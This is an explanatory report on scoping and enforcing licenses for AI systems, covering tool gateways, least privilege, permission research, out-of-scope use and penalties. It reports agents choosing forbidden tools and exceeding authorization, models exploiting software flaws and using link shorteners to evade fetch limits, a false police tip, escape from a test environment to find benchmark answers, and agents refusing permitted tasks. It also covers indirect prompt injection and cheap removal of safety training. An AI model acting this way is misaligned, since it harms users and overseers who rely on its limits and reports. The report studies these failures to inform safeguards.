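*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling a model which tools it may use with hiding the forbidden ones. Its 200 tasks were designed to tempt a model into using a tool outside its role. In one, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and orders an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund, which only a payments agent may do. When three models could see every tool and had no guidance, they chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When their instructions listed the permitted tools and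 forbade all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, the rate was zero.

The zero rate follows from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't there. The other rates may be higher than a firm would see today, because the models were small and had to pick a tool. A stronger model that could decline would probably do better. But a firm that relies on instructions has to measure the failure rate again for each new model, which it can avoid by removing the tool.

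Compared with written instructions, removing tools raised Llama's success rate on ordinary, permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access that the job requires. Firms apply it to agents with three main tools:

- An allow list names what the agent may use or whom it may pay, and the system refuses everything else.
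- An access token is a digital pass that the agent's software presents to another service, such as a bank. It states what the holder may do and when the pass expires.
- Approval before an action makes the agent wait until a person agrees.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because developers often don't know in advance which tools a task will need and are tempted to grant access to all of them. Agents then use more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

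Limiting only which tools an agent can use is too coarse for a payment license. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege to the details of each call, such as the recipient and amount, to the data the call returns, and to any authority the agent passes to another agent.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeping agent is allowed to read the wholesaler's invoices and pay approved suppliers up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day. A timber supplier sends an invoice for $480.

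1. The firm's login server gives the agent a token that lasts one hour and covers this client only.
2. A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, shows the agent two tools. One reads invoices and the other requests payments.
3. The agent asks for the invoice. The invoice store checks the token and releases the file.
4. The agent requests a payment of $480 to the timber supplier. The gateway looks up the supplier on the approved list, compares the amount with $500 and adds it to the day's total. It takes the bank account number from the firm's own records, so a false number on the invoice has no effect.
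5. The bookkeeper compares the request with the invoice and approves it.
6. The bank checks that the gateway sent the request, then pays.

The language model generates the request but has no role in checking whether the license allows it. The table shows what would happen to other requests.

| Request | What checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another client's invoice | Invoice store, from the token | Refused |
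| File a tax return | Gateway | The agent has no such tool |
| Pay an approved supplier $501 | Gateway, from the amount | Refused |
| Pay an unknown supplier $200 | Gateway, from the approved list | Refused |
| Make a fifth $480 payment in one day | Gateway, from the running total of $1,920 | Refused |
| Request a payment after two hours | Gateway, from the token's expiry time | Refused until the server issues a new token |

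Many agents run without a gateway like this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

### Breaches made of permitted steps

Suppose the supplier's next invoice is for $1,400. The agent could split it into three payments of less than $500, and the gateway would pass all three because they total less than $2,000. The firm could add a rule of one payment per invoice, but the supplier could then split the bill into several invoices. If the supplier charges $480 for timber it never delivered, the payment will pass every check in the table, because the gateway can confirm that the supplier is approved and the amount is low enough, but not that the timber arrived.

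Sharma and Grossman (2026) acknowledge in *AC4A* that their permission system can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action.

Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent may add suppliers to the approved list and another may pay them, together they can pay anyone, although neither could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across an organization before the agents start work. Agents can also keep permissions after they stop needing them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes whether each call is authorized from whether the agent still needs the permission. An agent that keeps its payment access after the month's invoices are settled may pass every check on individual calls and still have more power than its job requires.

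### Progent and AC4A

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new set of permissions for each task. A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

The agent may discover partway through that it needs more access, so the model can propose changes to the rules. Logic-solving software compares the two versions. The change takes effect automatically only if

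calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

which means that the new rules permit nothing that the old ones did not. Lowering a payment limit from $500 to $300 would pass this test. Adding a supplier would fail it and need approval. This matters when someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The hidden text may fool the model into proposing wider rules, but those rules can't take effect unnoticed.

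Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two standard collections of such attacks. It cut the share that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on one and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other, while the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests the system approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on the first collection, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, a workload a bookkeeper might tolerate.

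The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute benefit shrinks as models improve. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent covers only tool calls, so an attack that makes the agent give the user false information would get through, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. If a rule is too broad, such as one that allows payments to "any supplier", Progent will still enforce it as written.

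AC4A, a system by Sharma and Grossman, relies on people to choose permissions and lets them do so precisely. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading January's transactions on one card. The software works out what access a call needs and allows the call only if the user's permissions cover all of it. It applies the same check to parts of web pages, which is useful because many agents work through a browser. Sharma and Grossman tested the system in case studies, including a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The case studies show that the design can work with real services, but they don't provide an attack rate to compare with Progent's.

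### Permitted work that agents fail to do

A gateway can block a forbidden payment, but it can't make a model request a permitted one. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act when they have permission and refrain when they don't, using 135 pairs of nearly identical situations. In one pair, the agent receives a memo with instructions to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The text of the memo is the same in both cases, but it is labeled as written by a verified colleague in the first and by an unverified outsider in the second. The agent passes only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second.

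Ten models passed 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about permissions, and 49% when they had labels on each document and a list of what the user was allowed to do. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect gateway, which blocked every unauthorized call, would raise the figure only to 63%. In the other 37% of pairs, the model failed to do something it was allowed to do. When it gave a reason, the most common was that the data were sensitive.

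The models date from early 2026 and had only five turns to finish, so current ones may do better. Still, an agent that refuses a third of legitimate invoices is safe but not much use to a wholesaler that needs to pay for timber, and a regulator that looked only at blocked breaches would miss this problem.

### Approval by people and by other agents

Agents can also ask the user when they are unsure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave four models 286 tasks and deliberately left forbidden actions unblocked. The agents exceeded the user's authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the rest. Consultation may not have caused the whole difference, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is obvious. Giving the models more time to reason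 barely changed the rate.

If an agent asks about everything, however, reviewers will tire and approve requests automatically, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities*. They recommend showing the reviewer the riskiest part of a request first, and letting an agent take some reversible steps before approval, with a way to undo them. Acting before approval would suit ledger entries but not payments.

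Having another AI agent do the review would save time, but Gekker and colleagues consider it a weaker safeguard than a second person. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same forged invoice or follow the same hidden instruction. Gekker and colleagues would rely more on human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proofs that a system can't perform certain actions.

### Machine-readable licenses

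A gateway must be able to check what the license allows and whether it is still valid. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a certificate that software could read to do this. The scheme would give a deployment five scores from 0 to 100, including scores for risk and control. The deployment would have to reach the regulator's threshold on all five, so a good score for control could not make up for poor records. In safety-critical work, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

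The regulator would approve the system, approve it with conditions, or reject it. An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate stating its scope, conditions and expiry date, with a code that ties the certificate to the evidence behind the decision. A hospital, bank or insurer could look up the certificate and see at once whether the regulator had revoked it. The bookkeeping agent's gateway could make the same check each morning and shut off payments if the license had lapsed.

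This proposal comes from one author, who reports no trial of it on a real system. The signatures and the revocation list are the easy part, because websites already rely on similar technology. The scores are much harder. The paper defines the risk score as expected harm but requires it to be above a threshold, so a higher score presumably has to mean less harm. It also doesn't settle how two assessors would arrive at the same number for discrimination or job losses. A regulator would lose little by adopting the certificate without the scores.

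### Changing only the license record

In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested whether models act on a license they read themselves. The test covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi in 1,014 runs in November 2026. The license was permission to use Ren's own likeness. A fictional marketing team asked to use a portrait in a conference program or a skincare advertisement. In some runs, a record stated that Ren had agreed, refused, agreed only to the other use, or agreed and later withdrawn consent. Other runs had no record, or only a claim of spoken permission.

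When the prompt stated the rule that a valid license must cover the use, the systems followed the record. In the main set of runs, they allowed all 60 licensed requests and none of the 300 unlicensed ones. The whole experiment included 540 runs without a valid license, some of them in Chinese, and the systems approved none. When the prompt asked for an advertising brief and didn't state the rule, they wrote one without a valid license in 12 of 75 runs. ChatGPT wrote nine of those briefs, each with a warning about the license.

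In a second experiment, Ren kept the rule but added a note on where the image came from. With no license on record and a note that the portrait was AI-generated, the systems approved its use in 5 of 15 runs. When the note also named the marketing team as the image's copyright holder, they approved it in 8 of 15. The stated reason was that an AI-generated image doesn't show a real person, so the rule didn't apply, although the portrait was a recognizable likeness of Ren. Nine of these 13 approvals also included a statement that the use was not authorized.

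The study used one person and a handful of images, and repeated each test three times, so it can't establish how common the error is. The systems read the license correctly but misjudged whether they needed one, which suggests where to expect errors. A bookkeeping agent could make a similar mistake by deciding that a refund isn't a payment. Ren's task was also much simpler than those of Siu and colleagues, with one record to read and one decision to make. Comparing a date and a purpose with a record doesn't require a language model, so a firm would do better to leave that step to the gateway.

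### How firms set an agent's authority

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defense, cars, banking and telecoms. They asked mainly about AI in software engineering. The researchers sort an AI system's authority into five levels:

1. helping with small tasks under direct human control
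2. working within a set workflow
3. acting within one component
4. taking part in work on a whole system
5. operating across systems and organizations

Nobody described their organization as being at the fifth level.

Several safety-critical firms deliberately limited AI to completing short pieces of code inside components that people had defined. Ordinary software companies gave it more authority over coding, but usually gave it little authority in the finished product. Human review before action was the norm at almost every firm, and one bank required it for every AI system. A defense engineer said that national law made a human responsible for lethal decisions, so his firm could not remove that person even if the technology allowed it.

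Some organizations withheld access. A government digital service masked citizens' personal data before any language model saw it, so its staff did not have to trust the model with the data. A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work. Gekker and colleagues' warning applies here too, because separate systems may still share blind spots.

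A consultant on underwater vehicles described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency stop activated. The built-in limit worked, but the process for giving the vehicle more autonomy had failed.

Bosch and colleagues suggest that an AI system's authority should match the firm's testing, data controls, technical barriers and human oversight. Too much authority is dangerous, and too many controls on a system with little authority waste money. This is sensible, but they present it as a hypothesis for others to test. They recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, so the interviews give examples of what firms do but don't show how common those practices are.

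### Conditions for software and conditions for people

The table divides some conditions from the licenses and trials described so far.

| Condition | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers | The amount and the supplier | Whether the client owes the money |
| A bookkeeper approves each payment | That the bookkeeper's account approved it | Whether the bookkeeper read it |
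| The license ends when the model changes | The model's version, if the supplier reports it | Whether a fix to other parts of the product needs a new test |
| Doctronic's AI renews only listed drugs | The drug and the length of the renewal | Whether the drug still suits the patient |
| Nolla's AI treats only mild acne in adults | The patient's age, from an identity document | Whether the acne is mild |
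| Waymo's driverless cars stay off freeways | The car's position on a map | Whether the cars are safe enough to return |

Software can enforce a condition that depends on an amount, a name, a date, a place or a version, if the gateway gets that fact from a source the agent can't alter. A person has to judge conditions that depend on whether something is genuine, mild or reasonable. An AI system can help by flagging doubtful cases, but its opinion may be wrong and is only evidence for the reviewer.

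Regulators can often replace a vague condition with one that software can check, such as changing "small payments only" to "$500 or less". Such a rule will sometimes block a legitimate invoice for $510 or allow a forged one for $490. The license should therefore name someone who can approve legitimate payments over the limit, and keep that person's requests few enough to leave time for questioning suspicious payments under it.

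## How does AI come to be used outside its permitted scope?

A gateway can block a $501 payment only if the request passes through it. The bookkeeper could paste the wholesaler's accounts into an ordinary chatbot and ask for tax advice. The accounting firm could give the agent payroll work that its license doesn't mention. A stranger could copy the underlying model and run it without the gateway. The agent itself could find a way around the limits. All four are out-of-scope use, but a rule that stops the firm may not stop the stranger.

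### Doctors and off-label drugs

In medicine, people have used approved products for unapproved purposes for decades. The FDA approves a drug for the conditions, patients and doses listed on its label, but these limits restrict the manufacturer much more than the doctor. A US doctor may lawfully prescribe the drug for something else, which is known as off-label prescribing, although the manufacturer generally may not promote it for that purpose.

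Off-label prescribing is common, and the evidence for it is often thin. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that 21% of US doctors' uses of 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those off-label uses had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also give for pain, 83% of uses were off-label. A treatment with weak support may still work, since often nobody has run the trial, and a company whose patent has expired has little reason to pay for one.

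In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues followed 46,021 adults in Quebec whose doctors had recorded the reason for each prescription. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on off-label drugs and 12.5 on drugs prescribed as approved. After adjustment for differences between patients, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

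The extra harm was concentrated in off-label uses without strong evidence, where the rate was 54% higher. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was only 10% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The study can't prove that the prescribing caused the harm, because doctors may turn to off-label drugs for patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show. But the results suggest that the evidence for a use matters more than whether it is on the label. This comparison was possible only because the doctors had written down what each drug was for, and an AI license could require users to record what they use the system for.

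### Stroke software and chatbots

Doctors can also use medical software for more than it was intended to do. Some hospitals use AI to check brain images for a blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke. The software moves suspected cases up the queue so that a specialist reads them sooner. It does not diagnose a stroke and cannot rule one out.

In April 2022 the FDA warned that some health care providers might not know this. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) says that information from real-world use prompted the warning, but gives no number of cases or injuries. It also reminds doctors that some products were not designed to check every artery in the brain. A doctor who treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear could miss a stroke. The FDA could only advise against such use because, as BioWorld noted, clinicians remain free to use medical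 products outside their labels.

No gateway could catch that mistake, because the doctor runs the right software on the right kind of scan and goes out of scope only by drawing a conclusion that the result doesn't support.

People also use general chatbots for medical work that no regulator has assessed them to do. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in 2024, and a fifth said they used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those who gave details, 28% had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. The doctors had volunteered for an online survey, so the true share using AI may have been lower at the time, though it has probably risen since.

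Patients do the same on a far larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that its new health service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ruth, the invented patient whose chest feels tight on the stairs, would probably want to know what was wrong with her whatever the disclaimer said. Such a disclaimer can put a use out of scope without making it less common, as Tesla's manual did with the use of Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

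Some of this use helps people, particularly those who can't get an appointment. But comparing it to off-label prescribing makes it seem safer than it is, because a patient alone with a chatbot has no trained doctor who can examine them and may have to answer for the result.

### Police cameras in New Orleans

Organizations that deploy AI often gradually expand what they use it for. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in 2020. Two years later, the city council let them use it to search for specific suspects in violent crimes and required reports on its use.

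By 2023, however, a nonprofit's camera network was comparing the faces of passersby with a watch list and sending alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post revealed the practice in May 2025. It reported that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, a few of them for nonviolent crimes, and that the department had left these cases out of its reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April. The council then received a proposal to legalize live facial recognition.

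The permitted use was a search for one suspect after a crime, whereas the live cameras checked everyone who walked past. The second use can look like a small extension of the first because both match a face against a database. The police didn't have to buy or install anything, because the nonprofit already had the cameras. A license limited to equipment the department owned would not have covered these cameras.

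Sometimes a government expands a system's permitted uses through a law that already exists. When Singapore introduced its TraceTogether app during the pandemic, ministers assured the public that the data would be used only to trace the contacts of infected people. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder investigation. After public anger, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

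TraceTogether was a simple Bluetooth app, but an AI license could fail in the same way. If a hospital's license lets an AI system read patient records only for treatment, the license should also state whether the police can demand what the system has inferred. Lawmakers can also allow wider use in the original law, as the Clinical AI Services Act does with its "high-need" exemption from patient limits.

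### The EU rule on a changed purpose

The European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on a system's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk when it was not before. The article expressly covers general-purpose AI systems.

Suppose a retailer buys a general writing assistant to draft emails, then uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and register it. The assistant's supplier would no longer count as the provider of that particular system. It would still have to give the retailer information and technical help,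 unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk, and the Act counts changing the purpose for which the system was assessed as a substantial modification. A company that switched an AI system from ranking job applicants to grading students could fall under this rule. A company that switched its writing assistant from emails to advertisements would not, because neither use is high-risk.

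The rule sensibly puts the duty on the party that chose the new use, since the supplier may never hear of it. But it also gives that party a reason to describe the new use as the old one. The retailer might say that its assistant only summarizes applications and that a manager ranks them. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, so whether the retailer has any of these duties could depend on what counts as summarizing.

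EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the retailer can change the assistant's purpose without taking on a provider's high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

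### People who copy the model

A license for use depends on somebody controlling access to the system. That control ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on.

Restricting who receives a model's weights may not keep the model within its permitted scope for long. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, for noncommercial use only. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly for anyone to download. The people who took the leaked copy had never agreed to Meta's terms.

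Other developers publish their weights openly and attach conditions. The Conversation describes a family of these licenses called OpenRAIL, which let anyone use, adapt and share a model provided they don't use it to break the law, discriminate or impersonate people without consent. A developer can add conditions for a particular product, so the maker of a model that sorts apples could forbid people to use it on oranges. By around the start of 2024, more than 35,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, carried one of these licenses.

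Enforcement would resemble the fight against music piracy, with warning letters and occasional lawsuits. That may be enough to deter an accounting firm, but it does little to stop an anonymous hacker. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also attached a restrictive license to the weights of its Kimi K3 model. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The license is unlikely to have deterred anyone who downloaded the model for that purpose.

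Better safeguards might not solve the problem, because people can remove them from a downloaded model. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 by training it further on examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The computing cost less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

### Training on another model's answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and training a small version of LLaMA on them. The resulting model followed instructions in a similar way to OpenAI's.

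Companies have since accused competitors of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its figures because they can't see its account records.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, weakens the existing model's license. A license for a specific model version doesn't cover the new model, which has different weights and a different owner. The original supplier's terms may forbid using the answers to train a competitor, but they bind the account holder, not everyone who later downloads the new model. The new model also lacks any classifiers that filtered requests to the original, because those are separate programs that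 the new developer never had.

A model distilled from another, meaning trained on its answers, is usually an imperfect copy. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in tests of exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. Answers to ordinary questions may teach a model little about a skill that few of those questions involve. This is some reassurance for regulators, but they would still have to test each distilled model.

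### Removing one ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that can't control what people do with a published model could try to leave out the dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 before publishing the weights in November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used later in training. The company wanted to keep the model good at ordinary programming without publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

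The table shows the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

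The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

Moonshot met its own goal in one sense, since the released model scored below an open model that people could already get. But it was much better at hacking than the previous Kimi.

Hacking ability is hard to remove from a model because it overlaps with useful programming skills. Finding out why a program crashes takes many of the same skills as making it crash. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot had kept the programming ability that makes much of the hacking possible.

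Filtering can work better on specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training text of small language models. The models contained much less knowledge of the subject, performed normally on others, and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training (a token is a short piece of text). However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A developer might thus find it easier to leave out the recipe for a pathogen, which is a set of facts, than the ability to find a software bug.

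In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two models on three simulated networks. It found that K3.1 Pro was highly capable and was the first model with published weights to perform comparably to Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest network.

In June the US government allowed only listed organizations to use Mythos 5. By November anyone with enough hardware could download a model of similar hacking ability, and nobody can withdraw it. The restriction still gave defenders about five months to fix flaws. A license for a single dangerous model should perhaps state how long its regulator expects that head start to last.

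### When the system crosses the line

An AI system can also leave its scope when nobody wants it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
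- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US. Anthropic left out the organizations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

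Anthropic attributes most of the reported cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation is plausible, because rewarding a model for finishing tasks may also teach it to treat a barrier as part of the task. But it fits the murder tip poorly, because nothing blocked Haiku from finishing a task there. Its assignment was so loose that sending a false statement to the police counted as an example.

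A software limit can fail if the tool enforcing it checks only the web address that the agent supplies. Link shorteners give a page a second address that forwards visitors to the original, so the tool may approve a page that it would otherwise have refused. The bookkeeping agent's gateway would need to check where a link finally leads, just as it takes account numbers from the firm's own records instead of the invoice.

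A more serious case came from a British government test of hacking ability. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and used a version without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The 21% rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but the incident shows that describing a target to a capable agent doesn't confine the agent to that target.

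The problem also occurs in models other than Claude. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is more dependable for now, because it works even if the new training doesn't.

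### What narrower wording can close

The bookkeeping agent's license could state its limits in loose or precise terms. The table gives some loose terms, a tighter version of each, and a breach that could still happen under the tighter version.

| Loose wording | Narrower wording | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Bookkeeping" | Drafting ledger entries and preparing supplier payments for one client | The bookkeeper asks an ordinary chatbot about the client's tax |
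| "The firm's agent" | Any AI system, whoever owns it, that handles this client's accounts for the firm | A stranger runs a copy of the model |
| "Checking invoices" | Flagging invoices for the bookkeeper to read; an unflagged invoice is not an approved one | The bookkeeper stops reading the unflagged invoices |
| "Online research" | Reading pages on listed sites, with no forms and no redirects elsewhere | The agent finds a flaw in the tool that enforces the list |

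Narrower wording restrains the deployer most. An accounting firm that has to renew its license can't easily claim that "preparing supplier payments" includes payroll, and its lawyers will probably say so before it tries. Precise wording also makes a breach easier to prove, but it doesn't prevent one. The New Orleans police, for example, exceeded fairly clear limits.

A restricted license helps users who have misunderstood the product, such as a doctor who thinks that stroke software can rule out a stroke, but it won't stop someone who knows the limit and has a reason to ignore it. It does almost nothing to control copies of the system, because the person running one may have no license to lose. Rules for the original developer, such as whether it may publish the weights, have a better chance of working.

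For the system itself, a license's wording matters only if engineers can turn it into a control. They can build a tool that blocks every form, but Anthropic could not enforce the government's limit on nationality, however clear it was.

Each time a regulator narrows a license by removing a use, some people who had good reasons for that use end up out of scope. The Quebec study found little or no extra harm from off-label drugs when strong evidence supported the use. A doctor who kept strictly to the label would have denied patients those treatments.

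## How can breaches be detected and punished?

A teenager who drives home at midnight on a provisional license may be breaking the law, but a police officer passing the car usually can't tell the driver's age or license type. Even so, most novice drivers seem to follow the rules.

Surveys are a weak way to measure how often young drivers break licensing rules, because the drivers have a reason to lie. Researchers can use crash records instead. When only one driver is at fault in a two-car crash, the other just happened to be there, so drivers who weren't at fault are roughly a random sample of the people on the road. Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, applied this method to 90,267 crashes to estimate how common unlicensed driving was among 16- and 17-year-olds. In a 2017 New Jersey study, Allison Curry and colleagues used it to estimate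 that novices kept to the night limit on about 97% of their trips and to the passenger limit on about 92%.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because most trips happen during the day anyway. If teenagers would otherwise have made 10% of their trips during curfew hours and still made 3%, the curfew stopped only about 70% of those trips.

Parents probably do much of the enforcement. They often own the car and know when it comes home, so they are far more likely than the police to notice a breach. *Novice drivers* (2013), an earlier British review by Kinnear, Lloyd and colleagues, suggests that parents' strong approval of graduated licensing may help families enforce it themselves. In a California survey cited by Zhu and colleagues, 59% of teenagers adapted to the night limit by taking a parent or other adult along, and 58% by driving earlier. Only 5% said the limit greatly restricted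 what they wanted to do.

An accounting firm can see what its AI agent does every day, much as a parent can with a child. But parents want their child to get home safely, whereas the firm may profit from a breach.

### Novice decals and suspended drivers

To make novices easier to spot, New Jersey has since May 2010 required drivers under 21 with a learner or intermediate license to put a reflective decal on their license plates. *New Jersey GDL Decals and Vehicle Identifiers Research*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that in the first year, crashes among intermediate drivers fell by 9% and citations for breaking the license's limits rose by 14%. The researchers estimated that the decals kept 1,624 drivers from crashing.

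A later study found no such benefit for learners. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that their crash rate did not change and that police cited 2 per 10,000 learners both before and after the rule. The two results are compatible because a learner already has an adult in the car.

It is unclear why the decals would have helped intermediate drivers. If the decals discouraged forbidden passengers, crashes with young passengers should have fallen more than other crashes, but they also fell by 9%. If other motorists gave marked cars more room, crashes between vehicles should have fallen most, but they fell by 8%. The study compared New Jersey with its own past, so a general decline in teenage crashes could explain part of the result.

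Taking away a driver's license does not physically prevent them from driving. American officials often cite an estimate that 75% of suspended drivers keep driving. The figure is rough, because these drivers try not to attract attention and police mostly find them after stopping them for something else. Suspension can still reduce crashes, as it did among drunk drivers in Quebec.

In Britain, about 10% of new drivers are caught committing an offense within two years of passing their test, and about 2% lose their license under the penalty points rule. Kinnear and colleagues found that drivers who lost their license and passed the test again were considerably more likely to reoffend than other novices. They may have been worse drivers to begin with, but the result is a reason to monitor an AI system closely when it returns from a suspension.

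### When a breach pays

A firm that cares only about money will break a limit if

gain from the breach > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a large accounting firm could earn extra money by having its bookkeeping agent run payroll, which the license forbids. The regulator could fine the firm up to $1 million and suspend its license for 90 days. The firm earns $20,000 a day in profit from the licensed service, so the suspension would cost it another $1.8 million. The table shows how much the firm would have to gain for the breach to be profitable.

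| Chance of detection | Fine only | Fine and suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $280,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |

If payroll would bring in $200,000, the fine alone deters the firm only when the chance of detection is at least 20%. With the suspension as well, a chance of about 7% is enough.

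Once the suspension lasts longer than 50 days, it matters more than the fine, because the lost profit exceeds the fine's $1 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than a day's sales, so even a short suspension would hurt more than the fine. A small firm that makes $500 a day would lose only $45,000 in 90 days, so the fine would be the greater threat, though the firm might go bankrupt before paying it.

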